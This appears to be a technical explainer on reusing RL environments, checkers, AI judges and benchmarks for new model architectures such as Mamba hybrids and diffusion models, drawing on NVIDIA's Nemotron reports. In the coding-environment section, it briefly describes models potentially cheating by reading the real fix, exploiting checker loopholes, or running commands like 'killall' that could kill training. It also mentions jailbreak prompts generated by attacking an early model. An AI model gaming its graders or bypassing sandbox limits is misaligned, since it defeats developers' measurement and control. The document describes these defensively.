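# Reusing today's benchmarks, training environments and AI graders for a new AI architecture

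## What a new architecture could inherit, and why it matters

Developers train and test large language models with tools that are separate from the model's own network: practice tasks with automatic scoring, models that predict which of two answers people would prefer, other language models that grade answers, and collections of benchmarks. They built nearly all of these tools for the transformer, a design that a team at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer relates each token (a word or part of a word) to other tokens through an operation called attention, and it usually writes one token at a time, left to right. A model's architecture is the design of its network and the way it produces output, and doesn't include its data or training tasks.

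Suppose a laboratory has a model that is not a transformer but has learned well in small experiments. Investors have paid for computing power, and the staff want to know which of the industry's existing tools they can use immediately. Several companies are heading towards this question. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI magazine Transformer, describes AMI Labs, the start-up of Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and Ineffable Intelligence, the start-up of David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind. Each has raised over $1 billion to pursue something other than a bigger language model. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures.

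Such a laboratory would have plenty of existing material to use. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 companies that sell practice environments, and report that OpenAI bought hundreds of imitation websites as one-time purchases that it can reuse for future models. But reuse has mostly been from one transformer to another, so it is weak evidence that the same material would work for a new design. Scaffolding means the tasks, graders and tests together. The harness is the software that feeds tasks to a model, manages its memory and tools, and collects its answers, though many engineers use the two words interchangeably.

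### From raw text to a useful model

A language model goes through four broad stages before it is very useful. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) is a convenient example because it documents these stages for a model that is only partly a transformer.

In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in very large amounts of text. Each wrong prediction slightly changes its weights, the numerical settings that store what it has learned. The right answer is the token that actually comes next, so this stage needs no environment or grader. NVIDIA shortened this stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super by starting from the weights of the previous model in the series, then training it on 1 trillion tokens to match the output probabilities of a larger model in the same family, a technique known as distillation. A new architecture unrelated to existing models has no earlier weights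 to start from.

Graders do play a minor role in pretraining. To get more text in Indian languages, NVIDIA had Google's Gemma 4 translate English documents and then score each translation from 0 to 100. Translations that scored below 75 were rewritten and checked again. Gemma was acting as an AI judge, a general language model prompted to grade outputs, often using a written list of criteria (a rubric). NVIDIA acknowledges that a model may favour its own translations.

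A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on demonstrations of good answers and good tool use. This stage is the first to use environments, each of which consists of a task, the tools or simulated world in which to do it, and a rule that scores the result. NVIDIA built one for financial analysis, in which a model searches company filings, parses documents and submits an answer with its sources. NVIDIA had existing models work through the questions, then used the verified solutions in either fine-tuning or the next stage, depending on how hard each question had proved.

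That next stage is reinforcement learning, in which nobody shows the model the answer. The model in training, or policy, makes several complete attempts at a task, called rollouts. A grader scores the rollouts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA generated sixteen rollouts per task in its main reinforcement learning run, and software sent each one to the grader for its environment. That run and the specialised runs that followed used three kinds of grader.

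| Grader | How it scores | Use in Nemotron 3.5 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Checker (or verifier) | A program applies a fixed rule | Compiles C++ solutions to 2,847 olympiad-level problems and runs tests on them: 1 for full credit, otherwise 0 |
| AI judge | A general language model follows a grading prompt | DeepSeek-V4-Flash verifies answers in mathematics and science |
| Reward model | A network trained on preference data gives a numerical score | NVIDIA's own reward model compares chat replies with a fixed reply from Gemma 4 |

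Developers vary the order of training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training the earlier model in the series on checkable tasks first, then on software engineering, which had its own stage because its rollouts are so slow, and then on human preferences. For the 3.5 model, NVIDIA used checkers and reward models together from the start.

Evaluation is the last stage, although developers also evaluate throughout development. An evaluation suite is a set of benchmarks with the code that runs and scores them. NVIDIA collected most of its results, both for its own model and for the models it compared, through NeMo Gym, the same software that serves its training environments. This overlap between training and evaluation is normal. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people across the environment industry for the research institute Epoch AI's newsletter, write that any environment can be used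 for reinforcement learning, benchmarking, and producing demonstrations for fine-tuning.

By most accounts, much of the recent gain in models' usefulness comes from the stages after pretraining. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on an international scientific assessment, notes that developers increasingly look for improvements there. Kourabi and Patel, who are outside analysts, attribute 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training alone because, by their reconstruction, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. Even if they are right, those gains built on a strong pretrained model, and Transformer points out that most of what these models know still comes from pretraining. A laboratory that reused every existing environment and grader would still have to supply a network that had already learned a great deal.

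### The claim that text hides the architecture

The argument for reusing today's benchmarks, training environments and AI graders is that they exchange only a few kinds of data with the model. The model receives a task as text, sometimes with images or files, and returns text or an action, such as a command or a click. A grader then scores the output. If nothing else passes between them, the tools do not depend on the network's design, and a new architecture can use them from its first day.

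Formal definitions of an environment support this reading. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system that generates environments automatically, treats an environment as a triple E = (P, M, C): a task specification P in natural language, an interaction interface M, and a scoring rule C. The interface consists of the tools that the agent may call and a log O, which records every call, its parameters and its outcome. The score of an attempt σ is then a weighted sum of individual checks:

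R(σ, E) = Σᵢ wᵢ · cᵢ(σ, O)

Each cᵢ is one check and wᵢ is its weight. The formula includes the attempt and the log but not the network that produced them.

The software follows the same pattern. *GEM* (2025), a suite of environments for language models, copies the interface of OpenAI Gym, which reinforcement learning researchers used for games and simulated robots before they used it for language models. Its two main functions are reset(), which starts a task and returns the first observation, and step(), which takes an action and returns the next observation, a reward and a signal for whether the task has ended. GEM's introductory example runs this loop without a language model. It picks actions at random, and a comment marks where a real agent would go. OpenEnv, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, puts a similar interface on a web server. In its coding environment,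 the agent sends code and gets back the program's output, error messages and exit code. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym separates the components further, running agents, models and resources as three distinct kinds of server, as *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) explains.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) makes the claim most explicitly, stating that "agents need not use Codex or an LLM" (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent). Its framework, EnvTraverse, gives the agent a written description of the task, accepts actions in JSON (a standard data format), and returns files. This design permits other kinds of agent, but all the experiments used Codex with GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6. They show that one agent can move between environments unchanged, but they don't test how a different kind of network would perform in them.

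The trainer, the program that updates the model's weights, depends on the architecture far more than the grader does. In the agent training of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the stages after pretraining, the model's server returns text along with the numerical codes of the tokens, the log-probability of each one (the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it), and a record of which internal sub-networks, or experts, handled it. The environment passes all this on to the trainer unchanged. The weight update depends on this extra data, though the grade does not, and a network without experts would have no expert assignments to record. NVIDIA's final distillation stage likewise needs a probability from both the student and its teacher for every token the student writes.

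Reuse can also fail because of formatting conventions. When NVIDIA trained a specialist model for video, its scoring code gave zero to any response that did not enclose its reasoning in exactly one matched pair of markers, even if the answer was right. A model that reasons internally and writes only the answer would fail that rule every time. Someone could fix this in an afternoon after noticing it, but environments contain many such small assumptions.

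The harness also affects scores. Rodionov kept the model the same and changed a single instruction, which encouraged the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. Mean scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar visual games, rose by between 1.37 and 7.29 percentage points across four configurations. The gains came with higher cost, and he does not separate the effect of better procedure from that of extra computation. Still, if changing one instruction can raise scores this much, prompts tuned for transformers may well understate a new architecture's ability.

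### Three degrees of novelty

"New architecture" covers designs that differ enormously in how much they need from benchmarks, training environments and AI graders, so an answer about reuse that is right for one design can be badly wrong for another. It helps to sort the designs into three groups by how much they need.

Degree (a) is a hybrid that still writes token by token, such as Nemotron 3.5 Super, which mixes attention layers with Mamba layers. Mamba layers carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. The model still reads a prompt, assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks one and continues, so it gives the environment and the trainer the outputs they need. NVIDIA's run through all four stages is therefore good evidence that the tools carry over to a hybrid, but weak evidence about architectures that differ more.

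Degree (b) covers models that use text but generate it differently. The main example is the diffusion language model. In the common masked version, it starts with a row of blanks, predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident of, and repeats until no blanks remain. Many versions can also revise tokens they have already filled in. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a related method that starts from random tokens and refines blocks of 256 at a time. A checker that receives the finished program works the same way however the model wrote it. Reusing the usual reinforcement learning methods is harder, because they need the probability of the whole attempt, which generally can't be computed exactly for a diffusion model.

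Two cautions apply to degree (b). First, Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) point out in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that diffusion is a way to train a network and sample from it, and does not dictate the network's design. DiffusionGemma is a transformer, so it counts as a new architecture only if the term includes how a model produces output. Second, Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma from the finished weights of Gemma 4, an ordinary token-by-token model, so it inherited skills along with tools. Two models share a lineage if one descends from the other or if both come from a recent common checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Success within a lineage is weaker evidence about a design that starts from nothing. LLaDA, a diffusion model pretrained from scratch, provides clearer evidence.

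Degree (c) is the learner that starts without language, or that keeps learning while in use. Silver's company aims to build systems that learn from trial and error without imitating human data. LeCun's approach centres on world models, which learn from sights, sounds and other observations to predict the results of actions. Here the text interface becomes the obstacle, because the first element in ClawEnvKit's definition is a task specification in natural language, which a system without language cannot read. Some environments would still be useful. An imitation website that sends screenshots and accepts clicks at given coordinates needs words only for the instructions. Even there, a learner that begins with random behaviour may never succeed, and so may never receive a reward from the grader.

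A system that keeps learning while in use raises a separate difficulty. Today's developers freeze a model's weights after training and then measure it, so a benchmark score describes a fixed object. If the weights keep changing, the system changes during the test, and its score may depend on the order of the tasks. Such a system could still read and write fluently, in which case it could use most training environments from the start, but its benchmark scores could be hard to interpret.

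### Why the answer matters

The frontier laboratories already own the computing power on which a better architecture would train. If their existing graders and environments also worked with it immediately, the architecture could reach the frontier soon after its first convincing experiment, and safety researchers and governments would have only that interval to study it and prepare. If the laboratories had to rebuild many of their graders and environments, the transition would take longer and outsiders would have more chance to see it coming. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, expects a fast transition because the industry has already scaled up. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a brain-like learner to need very little further research to go from seeming irrelevant to surpassing humans.

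## Task environments and automatic checkers

The time a laboratory would save by keeping its environments depends on what information those environments exchange with the model. Coding tasks are a good example because they involve almost everything an environment can contain: a simulated world, tools, many turns and an automatic checker.

### A coding task from start to finish

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super to resolve GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests about a project's code. According to the paper *Nemotron 3 Super*, each rollout starts in a container, an isolated file system with a copy of that code. A harness called OpenHands gives the model the issue. The model replies with a command or a file edit, and OpenHands carries it out and returns the output, repeating until the model finishes or runs out of turns. OpenHands then extracts the model's changes as a patch, a text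 file that lists the altered lines. The environment runs hidden tests on the patched code and scores the result 1 if they pass or 0 if they fail.

| Step | What passes, and in what format | Does it presuppose a transformer? |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | A line of JSON identifies the task, and the container starts | No |
| Instruction | The text of the issue, with a description of each tool | No, but the model has to read text |
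| Command | A short JSON record with the tool's name and arguments | No, but the model has to get the syntax right |
| Output | Text from the command line, which the harness adds to the history | No, but the history can grow very long |
| Submission | A patch, which the harness extracts from the edited files | No |
| Tests | Programs run in the container and report pass or fail | No |
| Reward | One number | No |

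A command might look like `{"name": "bash", "arguments": {"command": "pytest tests/"}}`, which tells the harness to run the tests in the project's `tests/` directory. A diffusion model could generate the parts of that line in any order, and the harness would receive the same characters.

During training, each turn also carries the token IDs and log-probabilities that the trainer needs. These make the messages so large that NVIDIA switched to a faster JSON library.

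Much of the effort in building such an environment goes into stopping the model from cheating or breaking things. A repository normally contains the project's later history, including the real fix, so a model could look up the answer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on the largest model in the series, describes how engineers permanently deleted all later changes from each container and blocked every command that could download them again. The containers also share the host machine's operating system kernel, so for the earlier model NVIDIA added a filter against commands such as `killall`, which could have shut down the training job.

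None of this work depends on the model's architecture, so a laboratory wouldn't have to repeat it, but it would also inherit the remaining faults. NVIDIA acknowledges that scoring an attempt by its final test result sometimes rewards or penalises it wrongly, and a model that behaves differently from transformers may exploit loopholes that none of them has used.

### Mathematics, office work and screens

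A mathematics environment is much simpler. NVIDIA's *Resources Server* documents one in which the model receives a problem and can run Python code, with variables preserved between calls. The model then writes its final answer in a box, a typesetting convention from mathematical papers. The checker extracts the boxed answer and compares it with the expected result. It has no information about how the model reached the answer, and the box is the only requirement for the model's writing. NVIDIA's training also included formal proofs, which the model writes in the programming language Lean so that software can check every step.

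Many useful tasks have no single correct answer to compare a response against. NVIDIA's workplace environment gives the model 26 tools for working with five databases, including email, a calendar and customer records. The checker runs the model's actions on one fresh copy of the databases and a reference solution on another, then compares the results, so a model that books the right meeting through an unusual sequence of actions still gets full credit.

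The same sort of check works when the model operates a computer through its screen. The environment sends a screenshot, the model replies with an action such as a click at a given position or typed text, and the environment sends the next screenshot. When the model stops, a program can check whether, for example, the website's database contains the correct order. The model needs vision and must produce coordinates in the expected format. Neither requirement favours a transformer in principle, but a model with a new architecture that was trained only on text could not attempt these tasks.

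### How the libraries separate the model from the task

NVIDIA runs tasks like these through NeMo Gym, its open-source environment library. NVIDIA's *NeMo Gym* defines an environment as a dataset of tasks, a harness, a verifier (the checker) and the state of the simulated world. That definition is slightly broader than the one used here, which excludes the harness, but the software also keeps the harness separate. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the harness, the model and the scoring have their own servers, which exchange ordinary web requests.

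At the start of each attempt, a coordinating server sends the task to the resources server, which prepares the simulated world. The harness then sends a request to the model server and gets back text or a tool call. If it gets a tool call, the harness calls the tool and sends the result to the model. Once the model has finished, the coordinating server requests a score from the resources server, which returns the reward. Finally, the coordinating server closes the session so that the resources server can discard the simulated world.

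NVIDIA states that changing the model "doesn't require changing the environment". The introductory example for its NeMo Gym library connects a model using only a web address, an access key and a name. That model is GPT-4.1, whose design OpenAI has never published, so NeMo Gym can run and score a model without any information about its architecture. Only training needs the extra data about tokens.

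Other open libraries make the same separation. GEM and OpenEnv do it with their reset and step functions. Harbor, a format NVIDIA used to test its models on command-line tasks, stores each task as a folder that includes its own tests. NeMo Gym can also run these folders. It starts an isolated workspace, gives the agent access, runs the tests once the agent has finished, and reads the reward they wrote. Since the folder contains its own checker, a laboratory could move the task to different software without rebuilding the scoring.

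NeMo Gym's model server could cause trouble for more radical architectures. NVIDIA describes it as stateless, meaning that it stores nothing between requests, so each request has to contain the whole history of the attempt. This suits a transformer, and a Mamba hybrid can reread the history as well. But a model that updates its own weights as it works would hold information that isn't in the request. Engineers could work around this, because NeMo Gym allows a harness to manage its own model. They would need a separate copy of the model's changing memory for every parallel attempt, though, and reinforcement learning commonly runs sixteen attempts at each task.

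### Results from the Nemotron 3 hybrids

NVIDIA has used these environments at large scale on models that are only partly transformers. NVIDIA's *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super* reports 21 environment configurations, 37 datasets and more than 1.2 million rollouts for that model. The number of environments depends on what one counts. A diagram in *Nemotron 3 Super* shows between 25 and 37 "environment types" at different points in training.

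The environments covered mathematics problems (with and without Python), programming contests, science questions, logic puzzles and questions about long documents. Others used a rubric to score whether the model followed complicated instructions. Of the two safety environments, one discouraged the model from refusing harmless requests and the other trained it to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its rules. NVIDIA made the jailbreaks by repeatedly rewriting prompts to attack an early version of the model and keeping the ones that worked.

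At each training step, NVIDIA's model made 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks. NVIDIA found that training on every environment at once gave steady gains, while training on only one made the model much worse on other benchmarks. If that holds for other architectures, a laboratory will need a broad collection of environments from the start, which makes reusing an existing collection more valuable.

The total of 21 somewhat overstates how much the model learned from complete attempts at long tasks. For command-line programming, search, terminal use and customer service conversations, NVIDIA used a method called PivotRL. It takes recorded solutions, finds the turns where the policy's next action is uncertain, and rewards the policy for choosing an action similar to the recorded one. This takes much less compute than running the whole task. The recordings came from existing language models such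 as Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3.2. The model made complete attempts, graded by hidden tests, mainly in the separate software engineering stage.

Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, compared with Super's 120 billion. NVIDIA's report on Ultra shows what reinforcement learning added by comparing the model's scores after supervised fine-tuning with its scores after the main multi-environment run, before distillation.

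| Benchmark | What it tests | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniScience Non-Hallucination | Avoiding invented answers | 4.8 | 46.3 | +41.5 |
| TauBench Telecom | Customer service with tools | 55.7 | 82.7 | +27.0 |
| BrowseComp | Difficult web searches | 14.3 | 31.0 | +16.7 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 62.3 | 78.4 | +16.1 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 34.5 | 44.5 | +10.0 |
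| GDPVal | Professional office tasks | 23.2 | 28.9 | +5.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Resolving GitHub issues | 63.5 | 65.8 | +2.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming contests | 85.5 | 87.4 | +1.9 |
| IMOAnswerBench | Olympiad mathematics | 85.1 | 84.5 | −0.6 |

The model improved a lot at tool use and at admitting ignorance, but hardly at all at contest programming and mathematics. In those two areas, it had probably already learned most of what it could from the millions of worked solutions in its fine-tuning data, which other language models had written. The run also used AI judges and a reward model alongside the checkers, so the gains can't all be credited to the checkers. The results show that a hybrid can learn from these environments, but NVIDIA did not train an ordinary transformer on the same data, so it is unclear whether a hybrid learns more or less than a transformer would.

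They also show this only for degree (a), because both models keep some attention layers and write token by token. NVIDIA explains that Mamba-type layers can be poor at finding one specific fact in a long text, and that attention preserves that ability.

Reusing existing environments would save a laboratory a great deal of engineering but very little computing, since the new model would still have to make its own attempts at the tasks. NVIDIA's published training guide, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, describes a main run of about 178 steps with 8,192 attempts (rollouts) each, or roughly 1.46 million in total. By default, the run uses 256 nodes (computers with four graphics processors each). Of these, 172 generate the model's attempts, 64 update its weights, and only 20 run NeMo Gym and its AI graders.

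Software failures during reinforcement learning divide in a similar way. NVIDIA attributes 36% of them to sandboxes (the isolated workspaces) and tool calls, and 56% to the software that generates the model's text. A laboratory that already trains models this way will have fixed many of the sandbox problems, but for a new architecture it would have to write or adapt the text generation software and then debug it.

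### Where assumptions about current models get in

Engineers chose the interface's settings with current models in mind, even though the interface doesn't specify an architecture. The syntax of tool calls is the easiest example to measure. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports its model's scores on SWE-Bench, the set of GitHub issues, with three harnesses: 60.5% with OpenHands, 59.2% with OpenCode and 53.7% with Codex. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B also scores lowest with Codex, about five points below its score with OpenHands. Nemotron's gap was nearly seven points even though NVIDIA had trained it on several tool formats, including those of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

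The syntax is a modest obstacle, because a new architecture that reads and writes text could learn it from examples. Until then, it would lose points for reasons unrelated to its ability. When training a specialist software engineering version of Ultra, NVIDIA also penalised the specific tokens that made up a malformed tool call. That method requires the trainer to assign blame to individual tokens, which is harder for a model that writes and revises many tokens together.

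Length limits are built in more deeply. NVIDIA capped the text that Super could generate at 49,000 tokens in its main run, then raised the cap to 64,000, and allowed 192,000 for the software engineering version of Ultra. These numbers reflect what the models and their hardware could handle. Some environments also train the model to cope with its own limits. To train Ultra for long web searches, NVIDIA used examples in which the harness discards earlier search results once the history gets too long. A model with a different kind of memory might not need this training and might do better if it could keep the results, but testing that would require a different harness.

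Time limits raise a related problem, because they make results depend on speed as well as skill. Engineers have spent years making transformers run fast on today's chips, so a new design could be just as capable and still run out of time because nobody has optimised its software. The software engineering version of Ultra had at most 200 turns per task, and a separate version that NVIDIA trained for command-line work practised on tasks that could run for up to an hour. If an attempt by the software engineering version ran out of turns or time, NVIDIA excluded it from the weight update instead of counting it as a failure. That is sensible when slow attempts are rare, but a model with a slow architecture could learn nothing from a large share of its attempts.

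The Nemotron models can't show how serious this would be, because they are faster than comparable models. In NVIDIA's own tests, Super generated up to 2.2 times as many tokens per second as GPT-OSS-120B, an open transformer from OpenAI, so time limits that suit transformers were generous for Super. A laboratory can lengthen the limits for a slower model, but each rollout then ties up its container for longer and the training run costs more.

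The choice of tasks also depends on existing models. If a model always succeeds or always fails at a task, comparing its attempts gives it nothing to learn from. NVIDIA therefore removed the tasks that Super consistently got right after fine-tuning and arranged the rest by difficulty. For Ultra's contest programming, it dropped every problem that an earlier version had solved in eight out of eight attempts, leaving only about 3,500. Different tasks will probably be easy or hard for a new architecture, so a list filtered for Nemotron would suit it badly.

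A laboratory that still has the full collection can fix this simply by running the new model on all the tasks and filtering again, as NVIDIA did when it remeasured success rates before training Ultra. Old tasks that are too easy for the latest transformers could become useful again for a model at an early stage. But filtering this way only works once the new model solves some tasks, because if it fails them all, every task has the same success rate.

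A change of hardware can matter as much as a change of architecture. The public containers for GitHub issues ran only on x86 processors, the type in most servers, but NVIDIA was using machines with ARM processors. Users following NVIDIA's guide therefore have to rebuild one container for every task, about 7,800 in all. If a new architecture comes with new hardware, its developers may have to do the same, unless they run the containers on separate, conventional machines, which NeMo Gym permits.

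### What is public and what laboratories keep

Anyone can download much of this material. NVIDIA lists more than 100 environments in NeMo Gym, covering subjects including mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety. Nemotron 3 Ultra's published training data includes 206 GitHub tasks from the SWE-Gym collection and 7,610 from SWE-rebench-V2. A start-up with a new architecture could begin training on these environments and tasks without buying any.

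An environment's software can be published without all of its tasks. *Nemotron 3 Super* states that most of the model's training environments are open source, but NVIDIA's announcement says the company is releasing only about 10 of the 37 datasets. A laboratory that has only the software gets a working checker but has to find its own problems for it.

The most expensive tasks are also the most likely to stay private. For Ultra, NVIDIA worked with outside data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer. It also trained the model for office work on tasks from the vendor AfterQuery. In these tasks, the model reads supplied files and produces a spreadsheet, report or other finished document. Such tasks are slow to write and hard to score automatically. Public collections are much stronger in mathematics and programming, where a checker can grade thousands of answers cheaply.

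The market of more than 35 vendors that Kourabi and Patel describe exists largely to fill this gap. It favours companies that have been buying environments for years. OpenAI could train a new architecture on the hundreds of imitation websites it already owns, after making the adjustments described above. A newcomer with an equally good design could use mathematics and coding tasks for free, but would have to buy or build most of its office-work tasks before it had a product to pay for them.

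## What reinforcement learning still needs from the model itself

Hidden tests give a patch the same score whichever network wrote it, but the trainer then has to convert that score into changes to the network's weights. To do this, it needs the probability the network assigned to the patch, which diffusion language models can't compute exactly.

### From a score to a weight update

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Once each answer in a group of attempts at the same task has a reward r, the trainer calculates its advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group:

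Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the policy writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. If all four had been wrong, every advantage would be zero. The calculation up to this point uses only the rewards, so it would be the same for any architecture.

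The trainer then moves the weights in the following direction, where G is the number of answers in the group:

(1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here π(yᵢ | x) is the probability the network assigns to answer yᵢ on task x, and ∇ is the gradient, the change in the weights that would raise the log-probability fastest. In the example, the update raises the correct answer's log-probability with a strength of 1.73 and lowers each wrong answer's with a strength of 0.58.

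Only the term log π(yᵢ | x) must come from the network. The trainer needs this term's gradient as well as its value, so the trainer has to work with the weights directly.

The full GRPO formula, set out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), divides each token's probability under the current weights by its probability under the weights that generated the answer. It also clips this ratio, which removes the incentive to push it outside a set range. Left-to-right models can train without the ratio's correction. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports a test of a GRPO variant on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The final reward after 300 steps was 0.74 with the correction and 0.71 without it. But a trainer that drops the correction still needs the gradient of the log-probability.

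### Why diffusion models can't supply it exactly

A left-to-right model produces this number as a by-product of writing. It gives each token a probability based on the task and all the earlier tokens, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these. The log-probability is therefore a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer's probability is exactly their product, 0.36. Its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, and the trainer can get every term in that sum from a single pass through the network. The trainer can compute the same sum for Mamba hybrids, so NVIDIA didn't need a substitute for it when training its Nemotron models.

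A diffusion model can reach the same answer by many routes. Suppose the answer is "blue sky" and the model starts with two blanks. It might fill in "blue" first, with probability 0.5, and then "sky", with probability 0.8, which gives 0.40. Or it might fill in "sky" first, with probability 0.3, and then "blue", with probability 0.6, which gives 0.18. If it chooses the order at random, the answer's probability is the average of the two routes, 0.29.

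Ten tokens can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Zhan (2026), in *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models*, notes that the number of orders grows as the factorial of the answer's length, so summing over all of them is infeasible for an answer of a few hundred tokens.

The usual substitute is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a quantity that is never higher than the true log-probability. In the example, it is the average of the two routes' log-probabilities, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.27 instead of 0.29. For a long answer, the trainer estimates it in the following steps:

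1. Pick a random fraction t between 0 and 1.
2. Blank out each token of the finished answer with probability t.
3. Ask the network to predict the blanked tokens, add up the log-probabilities it gives to the correct ones, and divide by t.
4. Repeat with new random blanks and average the results.

This is close to the calculation the developers used in pretraining, so the code already exists. In reinforcement learning, however, the estimate is noisy because, as *DACA-GRPO* (2026) explains, a single random set of blanks may make the answer look easier or harder to predict than it is. The bound is also less useful for wrong answers than for correct ones. Raising the lower bound on a correct answer's probability guarantees a minimum for the true value, but lowering it for a wrong answer may leave the true probability unchanged.

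Taking more samples reduces the noise, but memory soon limits how many the trainer can use. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Policy Optimization for Memory-efficient RL of Diffusion Large Language Models*, explain that the trainer normally has to store the intermediate calculations for every sample until it has processed all of them. On their H800 processors, an earlier method could fit only four samples per answer for mathematics and two for code. Their method, BGPO, rearranges the formula so that the trainer can process one sample at a time, and they used 16 for most tasks. BGPO raised the score of LLaDA, the diffusion model pretrained from scratch, from 39.6% to 45.7% on MATH500, a set of school competition problems. The earlier method reached 44.1%, so the extra samples probably helped a little.

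The last problem is that diffusion models usually fill in the tokens they are most confident of first, instead of going in a random order, and more samples can't fix this. If the model in the example always starts with "blue", the answer's real probability is 0.40, not 0.27 or 0.29. *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between training and inference, and warns that it can make training collapse. The paper adds that even rounding differences between training and inference have caused collapses, so a hybrid could also collapse if its text generator and trainer calculate slightly different probabilities.

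### Using the steps the model took

A trainer can avoid the sum over all possible orders by recording the order the model used. Each step starts from a partly filled answer, and the network gives an exact probability for the tokens it fills in next. GRPO's formula then applies to individual steps instead of whole answers.

The drawback is the amount of computing. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a typical reasoning attempt takes about 256 steps, each requiring a pass through the network, compared with one pass for a left-to-right model. Researchers therefore use only some of the steps. Zhan's method, AGRPO, generates a 384-token answer in 128 steps and picks 24 of those steps at random for the update, which gives a noisy but unbiased estimate.

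Zhan also measured how the time per update depends on the number of steps. Generating the answers took about 43 seconds in every case. Calculating the update took 1.4 seconds with two steps and 28.2 seconds with 32, but the runs with more steps learned much faster. Generation is so slow for these models that a longer update calculation can be worthwhile.

AGRPO raised LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, from 78.2% to 88.1%. For comparison, Zhan cites DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter transformer specialised in mathematics, which GRPO raised from 82.9% to 88.2%. The models had different starting points and training data, so their similar final scores don't prove that the methods are equally good. Zhan also reported the best of several late checkpoints, which slightly inflates the result. Still, the gain suggests that a diffusion model can learn from a checker.

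In *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also train on the steps the model took. They used their method, TraceRL, to produce an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model that scored 4.5% higher on MATH500 than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a transformer from 2024. Because the comparison is between finished models, we can infer little from it about how much of the lead came from reinforcement learning.

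### What DARE kept and what it replaced

*DARE* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, April 2026) gives the clearest account of how much existing training software can be reused for diffusion models. The framework builds on two tools made for transformers, the reinforcement learning library verl and the evaluation suite OpenCompass. It keeps as much of them as possible and adds only the parts that diffusion models need.

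| Component | What the DARE team did |
|---|---|
| Outer training loop: generate, score, calculate advantages, update | Kept the usual structure, using verl |
| Sending answers to graders | Kept one shared system for all methods |
| Saving checkpoints | Kept one shared system for all methods |
| Benchmarks | Kept OpenCompass, and added software to run diffusion models in it |
| Generating answers | Connected different engines for different kinds of diffusion model |
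| Log-probabilities | Added ELBO estimates and step-by-step methods |
| Final training formula | Added a separate one for each method |

Yang and colleagues argue that developers can't simply reuse existing frameworks, because most assume that the model writes left to right, that it can give the log-probability of an answer along a single path, and that the software for generating text was built for such models. None of these assumptions concerns the graders. The team wrote new wrappers around the reward code, but these connect the graders to the rest of the system and don't change what counts as a correct answer.

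Replacing the generation software made training much faster. For models like LLaDA, which work on the whole answer at once, combining an engine called Fast-dLLM with faster attention code cut generation time from about 162 seconds to 73 and made the whole training process roughly four times faster. Designs closer to left-to-right writing can use more of the existing software. Models that write one block after another, and use diffusion only within each block, could use LMDeploy and SGLang, which were built for ordinary language models, and their training became more than 14 times faster.

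DARE also shows how much work researchers had been duplicating, since most teams had released each new method with its own copy of the model, generation code, reward code and evaluation scripts. The first laboratory to use a new architecture would have to build the missing parts, and outside researchers who couldn't see that work might rebuild them several times.

### The same rewards with different updates

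DARE runs every method with the same tasks and checkers, so it can show how much the update itself matters. The following results are for Dream-7B, a diffusion model adapted from the transformer Qwen2.5-7B. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP test writing short Python programs.

| Method | What replaces the exact log-probability | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
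| None (before training) | | 77.2 | 39.6 | 57.9 | 56.2 |
| CJ-GRPO | The steps the model took | 85.7 | 50.7 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
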